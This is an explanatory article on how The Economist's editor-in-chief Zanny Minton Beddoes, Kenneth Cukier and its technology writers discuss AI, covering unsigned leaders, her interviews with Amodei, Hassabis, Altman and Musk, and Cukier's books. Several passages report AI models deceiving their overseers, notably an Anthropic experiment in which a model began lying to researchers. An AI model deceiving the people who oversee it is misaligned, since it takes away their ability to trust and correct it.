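# The Economist's editors and technology writers on artificial intelligence: Zanny Minton Beddoes, Kenneth Cukier and the technology desk

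## Who speaks about AI at The Economist, and whose views are the paper's?

The Economist is a weekly publication covering politics, business, economics, science and technology. James Wilson, a Scottish businessman, founded it in 1843 to campaign against the Corn Laws, a system of British import tariffs. Its staff still call it a newspaper, though it has had a magazine format since 1971. Its circulation was about 1.2m in September 2025, and its readers include business leaders and policymakers, so its coverage of artificial intelligence (AI) has some influence. It is harder to tell whose opinions an article expresses than at most publications, because almost none of the articles has a byline.

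The Economist has an old and fairly strict custom of not naming its writers. They keep to a shared style, as if one person had produced the whole issue, and the issue doesn't print even the editor's name. Outside contributors do sign their opinion pieces, and staff journalists sign special reports, which are long surveys of one subject. An editor-in-chief traditionally signs only one article, on leaving the job. Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief since 2015, still holds the job, so the opinions of AI she gives in her own name are mostly in interviews, videos and talks.

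The Economist states its own opinion most plainly in its leaders, which are unsigned editorials. In his prospectus of August 1843, Wilson put "leading articles" first among the things he meant to print, and promised that they would apply free-trade principles "most rigidly" to the questions of the day. Articles outside the leader pages often take a side too, and readers have disagreed about how well they fit with the leaders. James Fallows, an American journalist, complained in The Washington Post in 1991 that the editorial lines contradicted the news stories beneath them, while the Chicago Tribune in 2005 praised the separation between the paper's reporting and its editorial policy. On either account, an article from the business or science pages is poorer evidence of the paper's settled opinion than a leader is.

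Minton Beddoes explained the present arrangement in May 2025 at the Sir Harry Summit, a journalism conference in London. Maher (2025), in *‘Search is going off a cliff’*, reported her saying that the paper's core output is anonymous, but that "you can't have anonymous podcasts, anonymous videos, anonymous newsletters". She said the paper was putting more of its writers' personalities into newsletters and that she was "delighted if our journalists have their own brand". The analysis stays unsigned because it is "a collective endeavour", produced by what she called the hive mind. She thought the balance between anonymity and personality was shifting for the better.

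If she is right about how the articles come about, several people have argued over an unsigned piece, and the result may not exactly match any of their opinions. Knowing who wrote the first draft therefore wouldn't settle whose view it was. The new openness probably has a commercial reason too, though she did not draw the link herself. On the same panel she said that publishers could no longer count on search engines to bring them new subscribers and had to work out how to become discoverable. Journalists with their own followings are one way to do that.

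### The people and their posts

Minton Beddoes was an economist at the International Monetary Fund before she joined The Economist in 1994 as emerging-markets correspondent. She became economics editor in 1996 and later ran business, finance and science coverage as business affairs editor. On 2 February 2015 she became the paper's first female editor-in-chief, a job she still holds in late 2026. She has interviewed several heads of AI companies for the paper.

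Tom Standage is the deputy editor and also edits The World Ahead, the paper's annual look at the coming year. He joined as science correspondent in 1998 and, according to SXSW London's *Tom Standage*, a 2025 conference biography, later became technology editor, business editor and digital editor. He edited Technology Quarterly, a supplement on emerging technology, from 2003, according to Edge's *Tom Standage*, an older profile. He studied engineering and computing at Oxford and has written seven history books, including *The Victorian Internet*, about the telegraph.

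Kenneth Cukier has been deputy executive editor of The Economist since at least 2023. IE University's *Chairs & Speakers* credits him with two decades at the paper as a foreign correspondent, technology writer and commentary editor, and Impact CEE's *Kenneth Cukier* also lists a spell as data editor. He hosted Babbage, the paper's weekly science and technology podcast, for about a decade, and has co-written books on big data and on the limits of AI. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Kenneth Cukier* still gives his outdated titles of senior editor and podcast host.

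The present host is Alok Jha, the science and technology editor. He was previously a science correspondent for ITN, a British television news company, and for The Guardian, according to SXSW London's *Alok Jha*. The Economist still called him science and technology editor on 21 August 2026, in the notes to *I, robot?*, an episode of its daily podcast, The Intelligence.

Alex Hern is The Economist's AI writer. He covered technology at The Guardian for 11 years and was its UK technology editor, according to SXSW London's *Alex Hern*, and he now covers the science and technology of AI. He appeared under that title on 16 September 2026 in The Economist's *The end of the world is AI?*, an episode of The Intelligence.

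The Economist called Ludwig Siegele its senior editor for AI initiatives in January 2024, in the notes to *Sam Altman and Satya Nadella on their vision for a world*, an episode of Babbage. It is unclear whether he still has that job in late 2026.

Other journalists speak about AI when the news requires it. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that it had solved a famous mathematical problem, Sam Wikeley, a science correspondent, was the guest on The Intelligence.

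### Statements, questions and unsigned articles

The best evidence of what any of these people thinks about AI is what they have said or written in their own name, in a talk, a podcast, a signed special report or a book. Even these statements need context. When Minton Beddoes said at the Sir Harry Summit that "AI is a huge opportunity", she was answering Thompson's suggestion that AI might connect audiences with journalism better than Google had. According to Maher's report of the exchange, she went straight on to what publishers must do to make sure that tomorrow's readers know about them at all. Her remark was about how people find newspapers, and it doesn't show what she thinks about AI and jobs or whether AI is safe.

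She also switches between "I" and "we", as editors do. When she told the same audience "We believe in free markets and individual freedom", she was describing the paper's views and presumably her own.

Headlines written by other people can also misrepresent a speaker's views. Info-Tech Research Group's *Go All In on AI* is an interview with Cukier, and the full title puts his name directly after those words. He may have said something close to that, or the host's staff may have wanted a slogan. Only his own sentences in the interview can count as his view, not the title or the host's questions.

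Podcast transcripts may also contain errors. In the notes to another episode in September 2026, The Economist warned that third-party AI had generated the transcript, that nobody had reviewed it before publication and that the company would not vouch for its accuracy. A missing "not" could reverse a speaker's opinion, so the recording is a better source for exact wording.

An interviewer's question is weaker evidence of her views than a statement. In January 2024 Minton Beddoes interviewed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The Economist said the interview's "thorny questions" included how to ensure that AI poses no existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. An interviewer might raise this because the prospect worries her, or equally because she thinks the worry is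 overblown and wants to see how two chief executives with products to sell would respond.

Questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are even harder to interpret. AGI means an AI system that can do the full range of cognitive work a human can, but speakers differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. An editor who asks a chief executive when AGI will arrive may be using the guest's definition just for that conversation, without endorsing it or agreeing that AGI is coming.

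An interviewer's questions are still some evidence of her views, because she chose them. If she raises the same worry with guest after guest, it is fair to conclude that she thinks it matters. Some questions also contain an assertion. Someone who asks "since AI will destroy many jobs, what should governments do?" is claiming that AI will destroy many jobs, unless she makes clear that she is putting someone else's case.

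An unsigned article can show what The Economist was prepared to print and, if it is a leader, the paper's own view. Readers can't infer a particular editor's view from it, even when that editor is responsible for the subject.

### The Mythos articles of April 2026

In April 2026 The Economist's business pages carried an unsigned article about Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. The article said that readers should not dismiss the warnings of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. That position is contestable because Amodei sells AI and gains when people believe his product is formidable, though a motive for exaggerating doesn't make his warnings false.

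A second unsigned piece, *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power*, which The Economist published on 16 April, turned to policy. According to its subheading, a laissez-faire approach was "no longer politically tenable or strategically wise" after Mythos. The article argues this partly from history. Small numbers of men, from John D. Rockefeller to Henry Ford, led America's great industrial innovations and grew immensely powerful by doing so. In the 20th century governments eventually stepped in, and the article cites the break-up of Standard Oil, the creation of the Federal Reserve and the break-up of AT&T. It argues that AI is so important a technology that a "Mythos moment" was bound to come. It also describes those earlier times as at least as polarised as the present, which weakens the objection that American politics is now too divided for similar intervention.

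The precedents support the claim that American governments can tame powerful companies, but they give much less reason to think that governments can do it quickly, or that breaking up a company is the right model for controlling a hazardous product. Rockefeller and his partners set up Standard Oil in 1870, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. AT&T lasted about a century before it was broken up. Both cases were also about monopoly, whereas the "dangerous power" in the headline seems to be at least partly a matter of what the technology can do, whoever owns it.

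Job titles are a poor guide to who wrote the argument. Hern is the obvious candidate because AI is his whole job, while Jha edits the science and technology coverage and Minton Beddoes interviews the heads of the companies concerned. But the paper has about 75 staff journalists, many of whom might write about a large American company or Washington's response to it. Even a correct guess would identify only the writer, since by Minton Beddoes's account the analysis comes out of a discussion among colleagues.

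Minton Beddoes has the strongest claim to some of the credit, whoever wrote the articles, because as editor-in-chief she sets the paper's editorial policy. The Economist is unlikely to take a line on AI repeatedly if she thinks it badly wrong. This suggests little more than that she was willing for the paper to print the two Mythos articles. She might have put the case more cautiously herself, or more strongly. The inference is weaker for an ordinary article in the business pages than for a leader, because she may not have gone over it closely.

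Her general principles don't fill the gap either. Eleven months before the piece of 16 April, she had told the London audience that she and her colleagues were "unashamed classical liberals". From that alone, a reader might well have predicted a softer line on regulation. The two positions are consistent, since plenty of classical liberals accept that governments should restrain monopolies and dangerous products, but classical liberalism doesn't determine how much restraint AI needs.

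Misattribution is easiest with the daily podcast, because the notes to an episode with a named correspondent sometimes link to an unsigned article on the same subject. Jha appeared on 21 August 2026 to discuss whether machines could ever be conscious, and the notes link to a leader on that question from the day before. On 16 September Hern discussed whether a pause in AI development was feasible, and the notes link to an article of 15 September about the difficulty of getting agreement to make AI safer. Jha and Hern may have written these pieces, but a correspondent can also go on air to explain an article that colleagues drafted or reshaped, and a leader states the paper's opinion whoever drafts it. What Hern said in the episode is evidence of his own view, while the linked article can be attributed only to The Economist.

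## What has Zanny Minton Beddoes asked the heads of AI companies, and what does she think herself?

Between January 2024 and July 2026, Minton Beddoes held at least six public interviews with the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic took part in four of them, so she could later ask him whether his forecasts were coming true. She asks mostly about power and money, and much less about how the technology works. She tends to give her own opinions while introducing a question.

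### Davos and Paris, 2024 and 2025

She met Sam Altman and Satya Nadella in Davos on 17 January 2024, two months after OpenAI's board had sacked Altman and then taken him back. Microsoft reportedly owned 49% of OpenAI, and antitrust regulators in the EU and Britain were scrutinising the relationship. According to The Economist (2024), the two men were upbeat and often said how much they agreed.

Her hardest question was about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The company's board would decide when it had built such a system, and Microsoft's licence would not cover it. Altman had just said that nobody agreed any more on what AGI meant. VentureBeat reported that Minton Beddoes put it to him that a decision by his board could throw the two companies' commercial relationship "out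 the window". Altman replied that the board would need time to reconsider, and that he hoped OpenAI would go on selling its products. She then asked whether he worried that a future board might suddenly declare AGI, given the surprises he had already had from this one. He joked that he believed in learning lessons early, while the stakes were low. Nadella said that governments and civil society would have a say in any case. Neither man explained what would happen to Microsoft's licence if the board did declare AGI.

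A year later she interviewed Amodei at Zurich House, again in Davos. Zurich Insurance's *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025) lists the subjects as the state of AI models, American leadership, export controls, energy consumption and living to 150. The insurer sponsored the session, and Economist Impact, the events and sponsored-research arm of The Economist's parent company, programmed it.

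In February 2025 she interviewed Amodei again, alongside Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, during an international AI summit in Paris. Gee (2026) published a transcript in *Letters #314/315*. Amodei guessed that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do anything a human can do remotely, at the level of a Nobel laureate across many fields. Hassabis defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans and gave it a 50% chance of arriving within five years.

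She asked both men whether they worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the development of the first atomic bomb. Hassabis said he worried about such things all the time and slept little. Amodei said that almost every decision felt balanced "on the edge of a knife", because building too slowly might let authoritarian countries win and building too fast might bring on the dangers of the technology itself. She also asked whether DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that had just shown how quickly others could catch up, meant that a small group of founders could no longer set the terms for everyone. Hassabis said it showed the need for international dialogue, which didn't really answer her question.

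Her best question in Paris was whether governments would co-operate before some disaster forced them to. The League of Nations had failed, she said, and the United Nations came only after a second world war. Amodei hoped that laboratory experiments could persuade governments instead. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to have good values, then told it that the company was secretly evil, and it began to lie to them. He thought the evidence would have to be about ten times stronger than that, and accepted that it might not exist.

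### "The Day After AGI", January 2026

The three met again at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 for a half-hour session. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) also transcribed it. Minton Beddoes compared chairing the session to having the Beatles and the Rolling Stones on one stage. She thought the session's title was slightly premature and began by reading the two men's old forecasts back to them.

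Amodei stood by his timeline. According to the transcript from the World Economic Forum, he said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code themselves, and that models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. He expected such models to speed up the development of the next ones, though they could not speed up chip manufacturing or shorten training. Hassabis kept to his slower timeline. He said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a machine can check the answers, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment to test it. He also thought that models could not yet come up with a good hypothesis.

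She then asked about closing the loop, meaning AI systems that produce their own successors with little or no human help. She called this the crux of the "winner-takes-all" theory, on which the first company to get there stays ahead for good. She asked whether AI would instead be more of a "normal technology", in which followers can catch up. That phrase usually refers to gradual spread under human supervision, so her use of it was narrower. Hassabis said AI was definitely not a normal technology, but that nobody knew whether the loop would fully close. He said some fields might need AGI first, and robots and other hardware would slow things down. Her question treated closing the loop and one company winning as the same issue, but the loop could close without a single winner if several labs got there within a few months of each other.

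She also asked Amodei whether a company without a parent like Google could survive until it had enough revenue. He said Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100m in 2023, $1bn in 2024 and $10bn in 2025, and that it would be crazy to expect growth to continue at that rate.

On jobs, she reminded Amodei of his prediction that AI might, in one to five years, wipe out half of the junior posts in office work, and told Hassabis that the labour market so far showed no sign of it. Hassabis expected new and perhaps better jobs in the near term, with some effect on junior posts and internships that year. After AGI, he said, "we would be in uncharted territory". Amodei agreed that there had been no effect when he made the prediction, but thought he could now see one beginning in software. He expected Anthropic itself to need fewer junior and mid-level people. He said workers had moved from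 farms to factories to offices before, but he worried that AI would soon improve faster than they could adapt.

When Minton Beddoes asked whether a popular backlash might push governments into doing what the companies would consider "stupid things", Hassabis called the public's fears reasonable. He said the industry did too little work of obvious benefit, such as AlphaFold, his company's system for predicting protein structures.

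The sharpest exchange was about China. Minton Beddoes described American policy as going as fast as possible and then selling chips to China. Amodei said that withholding the chips was one of the most useful things America could do to gain time. He wished he had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected, and asked why the industry could not slow down to that timeline.

"Well, you could just slow down," she said.

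He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement to slow down together would be very hard to enforce. If the chips were not sold to China, he said, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident they could work that out. She raised the administration's argument that selling chips ties China into American supply chains. He compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would make a profit on the casings.

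Amodei's answer reasonably explains why one company won't stop alone. He didn't say how big a lead over China would be enough for him to slow down, and she didn't ask. Still, her interjection made him say what his preference for more time depended on. Gee left her interjection out of his transcript of the session, so Amodei seems to ask himself the question and answer "No".

Near the end she said that over the past year models had shown they were capable of deception and duplicity, and asked whether this had changed the two men's minds about "an all-powerful malign AI". Amodei said he had always been concerned. He said Anthropic was documenting its models' bad behaviour and trying to correct it by studying their inner workings, and he saw real danger if companies raced without guardrails. Before Hassabis could answer, she broadened the question and asked him whether he had become more hopeful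 or more worried overall. He called safety a very tractable problem given enough time, but did not address deception specifically.

She closed by suggesting that, given what they had said, everyone should hope it took them a little longer. When Hassabis said he would prefer that, she replied, "Well, you guys could do something about that."

### Amodei in March 2026 and Musk in July

Anthropic fell out with the American government soon afterwards. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the talks breaking down, according to *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei then wrote a furious memo to his staff, which leaked. On 4 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain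 risk, a label usually given to foreign adversaries.

Amodei gave Minton Beddoes his first interview after the designation, for Insider, The Economist's video programme for subscribers. In his public statement that week, he had apologised for the memo's tone. According to *An interview with Dario Amodei* (2026), The Economist's unsigned write-up, he now wanted to "completely apologise" for the memo itself. When asked whether he would apologise to Donald Trump, he said he had apologised to the people he was talking to and was happy to speak to others in the administration. He still planned to challenge the designation in court because he feared it would scare off customers it did not legally affect.

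He said AI was too powerful for either private firms or governments to control fully, and that Congress needed to "step up". He also said he was doing everything he could to calm the dispute, although a Pentagon official said publicly that week that there was no active negotiation. The write-up includes no reply from the Pentagon.

Her interview with Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI lab xAI, came out on 23 July. Musk predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence within five years, and that by 2036 robots would produce so much that money would no longer matter. She asked how his companies would make money then, and how everyone would get the high income he promised. Musk said the Treasury should issue cheques. According to Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, she asked where the revenue would come from and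 told him, "If you just issue checks, you're going to have inflation."

Musk's answer was that abundance would cause deflation. He has a point, if his premise is right. When people spend money at a steady rate, prices rise roughly by the growth in money minus the growth in output. If the money supply grew by 20% in a year and output by 30%, prices would fall by about 8%. But if people lost their jobs and were sent cheques before the robots had raised output, they would be spending the money on an ordinary quantity of goods, and her objection would hold. She pressed him on how the economy would make the transition, and Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) reported that he wouldn't go into specifics. A few days later Vinod Khosla, an investor about as bullish on AI as Musk, raised a related difficulty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, quoted him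 saying that money would cease to matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

Il Foglio's *Elon Musk's version* (2026), a summary of this interview that the Italian newspaper wrote with its own AI tool, reports Minton Beddoes saying that AI is inevitable and that people must hope for the best and enjoy the journey. She was summing up Musk's position rather than giving her own, and he agreed with her description. Musk had earlier put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–20%, and he told her that he saw no realistic way of stopping AI. But he suggested that rival labs should get a week or two to test any much more advanced model before its release, and that the government should step in if several of them thought it dangerous and its maker refused to fix it.

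### What she has asserted herself

In Paris she told her guests that she had concentrated on the risks because they were important and "perhaps underplayed right now". This is about as directly as she has stated her view of AI risk, and her questions about deception the following January are consistent with it, but it doesn't show how likely she thinks a catastrophe is. Her remarks about slowing down are harder to interpret. She made three in one session, which suggests she wasn't just joking, but each was a reply to men who had just said they would like more time. She may want a slower pace, or she may only have wanted them to take responsibility for the pace they set.

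Minton Beddoes compared AI with globalisation when she asked about a backlash. In the 1990s, she said, some people lost their jobs, governments "didn't do enough", and the public reaction led to today's politics. She was in effect saying that governments should do more for displaced workers this time. The analogy is a better argument for acting early than for predicting when a backlash will come, because the trade backlash followed real job losses, and she thought AI had not yet caused any that economists could detect.

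She was dismissive about the prospects for an international AI body. Hassabis had proposed in Paris that countries collaborate on the last steps towards AGI through a "CERN for AGI", modelled on the European physics laboratory that many governments fund. In Davos she said a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are". She was judging whether governments would agree to one, given relations between America, Europe and China. Her question about the League of Nations suggests she might welcome such a body if it were achievable.

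She was blunter about her own industry. At the London conference in May 2025, Mark Thompson, the head of CNN, argued that search engines had been both a threat and a great help to newspapers, and that AI could be the same. Maher reported that she replied that this was "blindingly obvious" and that a dramatic change in search was already under way. She said search was "going off a cliff" only as a source of new subscribers, and she thought publishers whose existing subscribers come straight to their apps and websites were in a good position. She gave no figures, so her remark shows what an editor was seeing and worrying about but is a weak basis for estimating the fall in traffic across the industry.

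### Has AI affected employment?

Her most testable claim, made to Hassabis in January 2026, is that AI had had no discernible impact on the labour market. She said all the economic studies she had looked at attributed the rise in American unemployment to over-hiring after the pandemic, and that, if anything, companies were hiring people to build AI. She also cited economists' traditional warning against the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work, and said the evidence so far seemed to point to new jobs being created.

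This has held up fairly well for employment as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), economists at Stanford, called their August paper *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*. In *Generative AI*, published in October, the Banque de France (2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount in France.

The second half of the Stanford paper's title is a problem for her argument. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in other occupations since late 2022, well before she spoke. An earlier paper by the Stanford economists, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, published in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline for the same age group. The research was therefore already divided when she spoke, though she may not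 have seen that paper or may have found it unconvincing.

Her over-hiring explanation could still account for some of this. Software companies hired many junior programmers during the pandemic, and programming is also among the jobs most exposed to AI. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reported that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. But a general slump in hiring young people wouldn't by itself explain why exposed occupations did worse in America and France. "No discernible impact" was probably too strong for people starting their careers. None of these findings comes close to Amodei's forecast, but he made it in mid-2025 and it runs to about 2030.

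### Sponsors, access and the free-market line

If anything softens Minton Beddoes's questions, it is more likely the need to keep famous guests coming back than sponsors' money. The Economist's commercial arm arranged her January 2025 interview with Amodei and Zurich Insurance sponsored it, but the insurer doesn't make AI models and had no obvious reason to want him treated gently. The events business needs such guests to return, and so does she, as an editor with a video programme for subscribers. In Davos in 2026 she told Amodei and Hassabis that she would love to meet them again the next year. She also said she would resist asking what would become of AI companies that researchers don't lead, because she knew Amodei wouldn't answer.

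The Musk interview is the best evidence on the other side. Novak, who plainly dislikes Musk, contrasted her with podcasters who don't challenge Musk's claims about abundance, and the questions he quoted support this. She also challenged Musk over deaths following cuts to American foreign aid, and asked how his talk of a transformed civilisation fitted with his part in the "cesspit of social media". An editor mainly protecting her access would hardly have asked those questions. Musk may be a special case, since his politics gave her more to object to, and she was gentler with Amodei and Hassabis. The sponsored session is a single case in a different format, so we can't tell from it what difference the sponsor made.

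Alberto Garzón, a Spanish economist and former government minister, objected on political grounds, arguing in the socialist magazine Jacobin in August 2026 that The Economist's free-market line slights workers. He was criticising an unsigned article about Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, so his objection is to the paper and not to Minton Beddoes personally, though she shares its free-market views. But she also said that governments had failed people who lost their jobs to globalisation, and she kept asking Musk how people without jobs would get an income.

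Garzón's complaint is stronger when applied to the questions Minton Beddoes didn't ask. In Davos she asked what governments would do once AI had displaced workers, but not whether Amodei or Hassabis could build tools that displace fewer of them, as Acemoglu has urged the industry to do for years.

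## What does Kenneth Cukier think AI can and cannot do?

Minton Beddoes mostly asks what AI will do to companies, workers and governments. Kenneth Cukier, the deputy executive editor, has spent longer on what the technology can do. He has been enthusiastic about it since at least 2013, but his account of its limits has changed a good deal, and some of his positions are hard to reconcile.

### *Big Data*, 2013

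Cukier wrote *Big Data* with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford. *The Rise of Big Data* (Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger, 2013), an essay they adapted from the book for the journal Foreign Affairs, argued that cheap computing should change how people treat evidence. Statisticians had relied on small random samples because data was expensive. Now they could often collect all the data, or "n = all". They could also tolerate errors, because a huge messy collection often beats a small clean one. Google's translation system learned from billions of pages, many from the open web, and did better than an IBM system that had learned from Canadian parliamentary transcripts.

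The most contentious claim was that people should often settle for correlations and stop looking for causes. Big data shows them "what, not why, and often that's good enough".

The authors' best-known example is flu. Google's researchers compared the 50m most common search terms from 2003 to 2008 with flu records from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public-health agency. After nearly half a billion calculations they picked the 45 terms that tracked the disease best, without needing to know why anyone had searched for a phrase like "runny nose". The agency's figures came out a week or two late, whereas Google could produce an estimate almost at once.

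Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger acknowledged that the system might have overestimated flu in December 2012, and took this as a reminder that predictions are only probabilities. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Random errors would have gone in both directions. Possible causes include news coverage, which can prompt healthy people to search for flu, and Google's repeated changes to its search engine. The main objection to the book is that someone who doesn't know why a correlation holds can't tell when it is about to stop holding.

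Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, made a related point about "n = all" in the comments on his blog post *Big data needs big model* (Gelman, 2014). He told a reader that someone with all the data for 2013 usually wants to predict what people will do in 2014. For that purpose, even a complete record is a sample.

The method is safer when someone checks each prediction. New York City's analysts combined records on 900,000 buildings to decide which complaints about overcrowding were urgent, and the share of inspections that ended in an order to vacate rose from 13% to 70%. Inspectors still visited the buildings, so they would have noticed fairly soon if the predictions had stopped working.

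Cukier thought some of the criticism unfair. In *Framers*, a podcast interview recorded by the Institute for New Economic Thinking in about 2021, he said that causality was "still the gold standard" and that he and his co-author had always presumed the data would sit inside a model. He is right about causality, since the essay described knowledge of causes as desirable. The presumption about models is harder to find in the essay, which also said that "sometimes, we just have to let the data speak".

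### *Framers*, 2021

Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger next turned from data to the people who interpret it. In *Framers* (2021), written with Francis de Véricourt, a management scientist in Berlin, they argued that people think with mental models, or frames, which are simplified pictures of how something works. Using a frame well takes causal reasoning, an ability to imagine alternatives to what exists, and constraints that keep those alternatives practical. For example, a driver who has never changed a tyre looks at the jack and the wrench and works out how they might help, rather than wishing for an anti-gravity device. When a frame no longer fits, people can switch to another or invent one. Cukier and his co-authors call this reframing.

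Cukier gave INET an example from climate science. Rising temperatures alone don't show that humans caused the rise. In the 1850s Eunice Foote, an American scientist, found that carbon dioxide heats up more in sunlight than ordinary air and cools more slowly. Her finding supplied a cause. In the 1980s Inez Fung, a climate scientist working with NASA, compared simulations of Earth with and without humans. There is only one Earth, so nobody could have made that comparison from collected data.

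The book opens with an AI success that its authors credit to humans. Drug developers usually look for molecules that resemble drugs that work, but bacteria quickly develop resistance to antibiotics that resemble old ones. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT, and her colleagues instead looked for molecules with the right effect, whatever their structure. They trained a model on more than 2,300 compounds to recognise those that stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, then used it to search about 6,000 molecules and later more than 100m. In early 2020 they found halicin, a new antibiotic. Barzilay's team had framed the problem, chosen the training compounds and decided where to search. This is a fair account of halicin, but one case in which humans framed the problem can't show that machines never will.

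Cukier and his co-authors claimed that "computers and algorithms cannot frame". Their test case was AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess by playing 44m games against itself in nine hours, with no human input except the rules. It beat the best existing chess program and amazed grandmasters by giving up pieces for mobility. Cukier and his co-authors denied that AlphaZero had conceived anything, though it seemed to have come up with a new strategy. In their view, people studied the moves and drew the general lessons, while AlphaZero could "neither generalize nor explain".

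Cukier told INET that if someone removed a few squares from a chessboard, a human would adapt and the computer "would fall down completely". He said a person who has seen butter melt on a stove can guess what zinc will do in a furnace. A computer could list half a trillion alternatives in 30 seconds but couldn't pick out the meaningful ones in time.

This was a reasonable description of AlphaZero, which had to train afresh for each new set of rules, but it was too sweeping about computers in general. Today's large language models can answer the zinc question, and a user can explain a new chess rule to one in a sentence, though it may still play badly. AlphaZero also learned more than the book acknowledges. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that human chess concepts, such as king safety, could be read from the network's internal activity, although nobody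 had taught it those concepts. AlphaZero couldn't tell anyone about them, so the book was right about explanation.

They also warned against "hyper-rationalists" who want to hand human decisions to algorithms. In *Review of Framers*, Calum Chace, who writes books about AI, called this group an "Aunt Sally", a British term for an easy target. He said optimists like him want machines to take over tedious work so that people have more time to create and play.

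### The London Futurists podcast, 2023

Chace and his co-host David Wood later interviewed Cukier for London Futurists' *A defence of human uniqueness against AI encroachment, with Kenn Cukier*. They recorded the episode before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it came out on 19 April. According to Chace, Cukier suggested that AGI was probably fifty years away and was increasingly sceptical that it was possible. He called the idea of an AI with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human "crazy". He also thought it undesirable, because humans do so many unwise things, such as falling in love, smoking and getting confused about maths.

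A lot depends on that definition. If AGI only has to do the cognitive work that humans do, it needn't fall in love, and fifty years already looks like much too long an estimate. But success at work could never prove that a system is AGI if the definition requires it to match humans in every respect.

Cukier also argued that human intelligence has a magical, spiritual dimension that no machine can reproduce, and concluded that machines can never be conscious. The show notes connect this to an ancient Greek distinction between *logos*, truth reached by explicit reasoning, and *mythos*, truth found in stories and symbols. His last argument was about whether people should build AGI, rather than whether they can. He said building it would be the pinnacle of human hubris and even idolatrous, since people would be trying to become godlike.

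He also argued that people can't build the equal of the human mind because they don't understand how the mind works. Chace replied that the Wright brothers flew without understanding how birds fly, and that engineers built steam engines before anyone knew the laws of thermodynamics. Chace exaggerated the Wrights' ignorance, since they had tested many wing shapes in a wind tunnel, but the steam engine is a good example, and his reply defeats the argument as he reports it. *Framers* draws a different lesson from the Wrights, that no amount of data and processing power could have turned bicycle parts into an aeroplane without a mental model. Both points can be right, because an inventor may need a new idea but not a complete theory.

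On consciousness, Chace imagined a patient with a fatal brain disease whose doctors replace her neurons, one at a time, with silicon equivalents. At what point would her consciousness disappear? Anyone who thinks silicon can't be conscious must either name a point or say that her experience fades while she goes on talking normally. Cukier could accept that it fades, though this sounds odd. Even if she stayed conscious throughout, this would show only that a silicon copy of a human brain can be conscious. A language model is built quite differently, so we can't learn much about it from the thought experiment.

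### The December 2025 interview

Cukier sounded much more impressed with AI in a podcast interview with Info-Tech Research Group, published on 8 December 2025. He called it overhyped because $3trn of investment over about four years had no precedent in corporate research, and even the railway mania of the 1800s was spread over a longer period. A large sum isn't proof of hype, though, unless the returns disappoint. He also called AI underhyped because it can "pierce the frontier of knowledge" and find things for which humans have no theory.

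His example was a Google system that examined scans of the retina for signs of heart disease. He said it could tell with about 85% accuracy whether someone smoked, estimate age to within five years about 75% of the time and identify sex with about 97% accuracy. Ophthalmologists hadn't known that a scan could reveal a person's sex.

The discovery is real, but some of Cukier's figures are wrong. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2018) reported an "area under the curve" of 0.97 for sex, which is different from accuracy. It is the probability that the system rates a randomly chosen man's scan as more male than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing would give 0.5. Classifying people one at a time is harder, because the system needs a single cut-off score for everyone. If the scores for each sex follow bell curves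 of equal width, 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%. That is an error rate of about 9%, whereas Cukier spoke of 3%.

The figure was only 0.71 for smoking and 0.70 for heart attacks and other major cardiac events. The average error for age was 3.26 years, which fits what Cukier said fairly well. His main point still holds, since 91% would also have astonished ophthalmologists. But he also asked what society will do when the 3% of errors are missed cancers or exploding rockets, and the error rate matters a great deal to that question.

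He then predicted, more boldly, that people soon won't be able to reason through how AI reached a conclusion, "but we will know that it's going to be valid". When a machine beat the best Go players, by contrast, people could study its moves and form a mental model of what it was doing. The prediction is closer to *Big Data* than to *Framers*, and he described AI as "absolutely a continuation" of the big-data revolution. It also shares the flu tracker's weakness. Researchers can test a system on new cases, but without an explanation they don't know when it will stop working. Retinas probably change less than search habits do, so the danger is smaller in his example than in many others.

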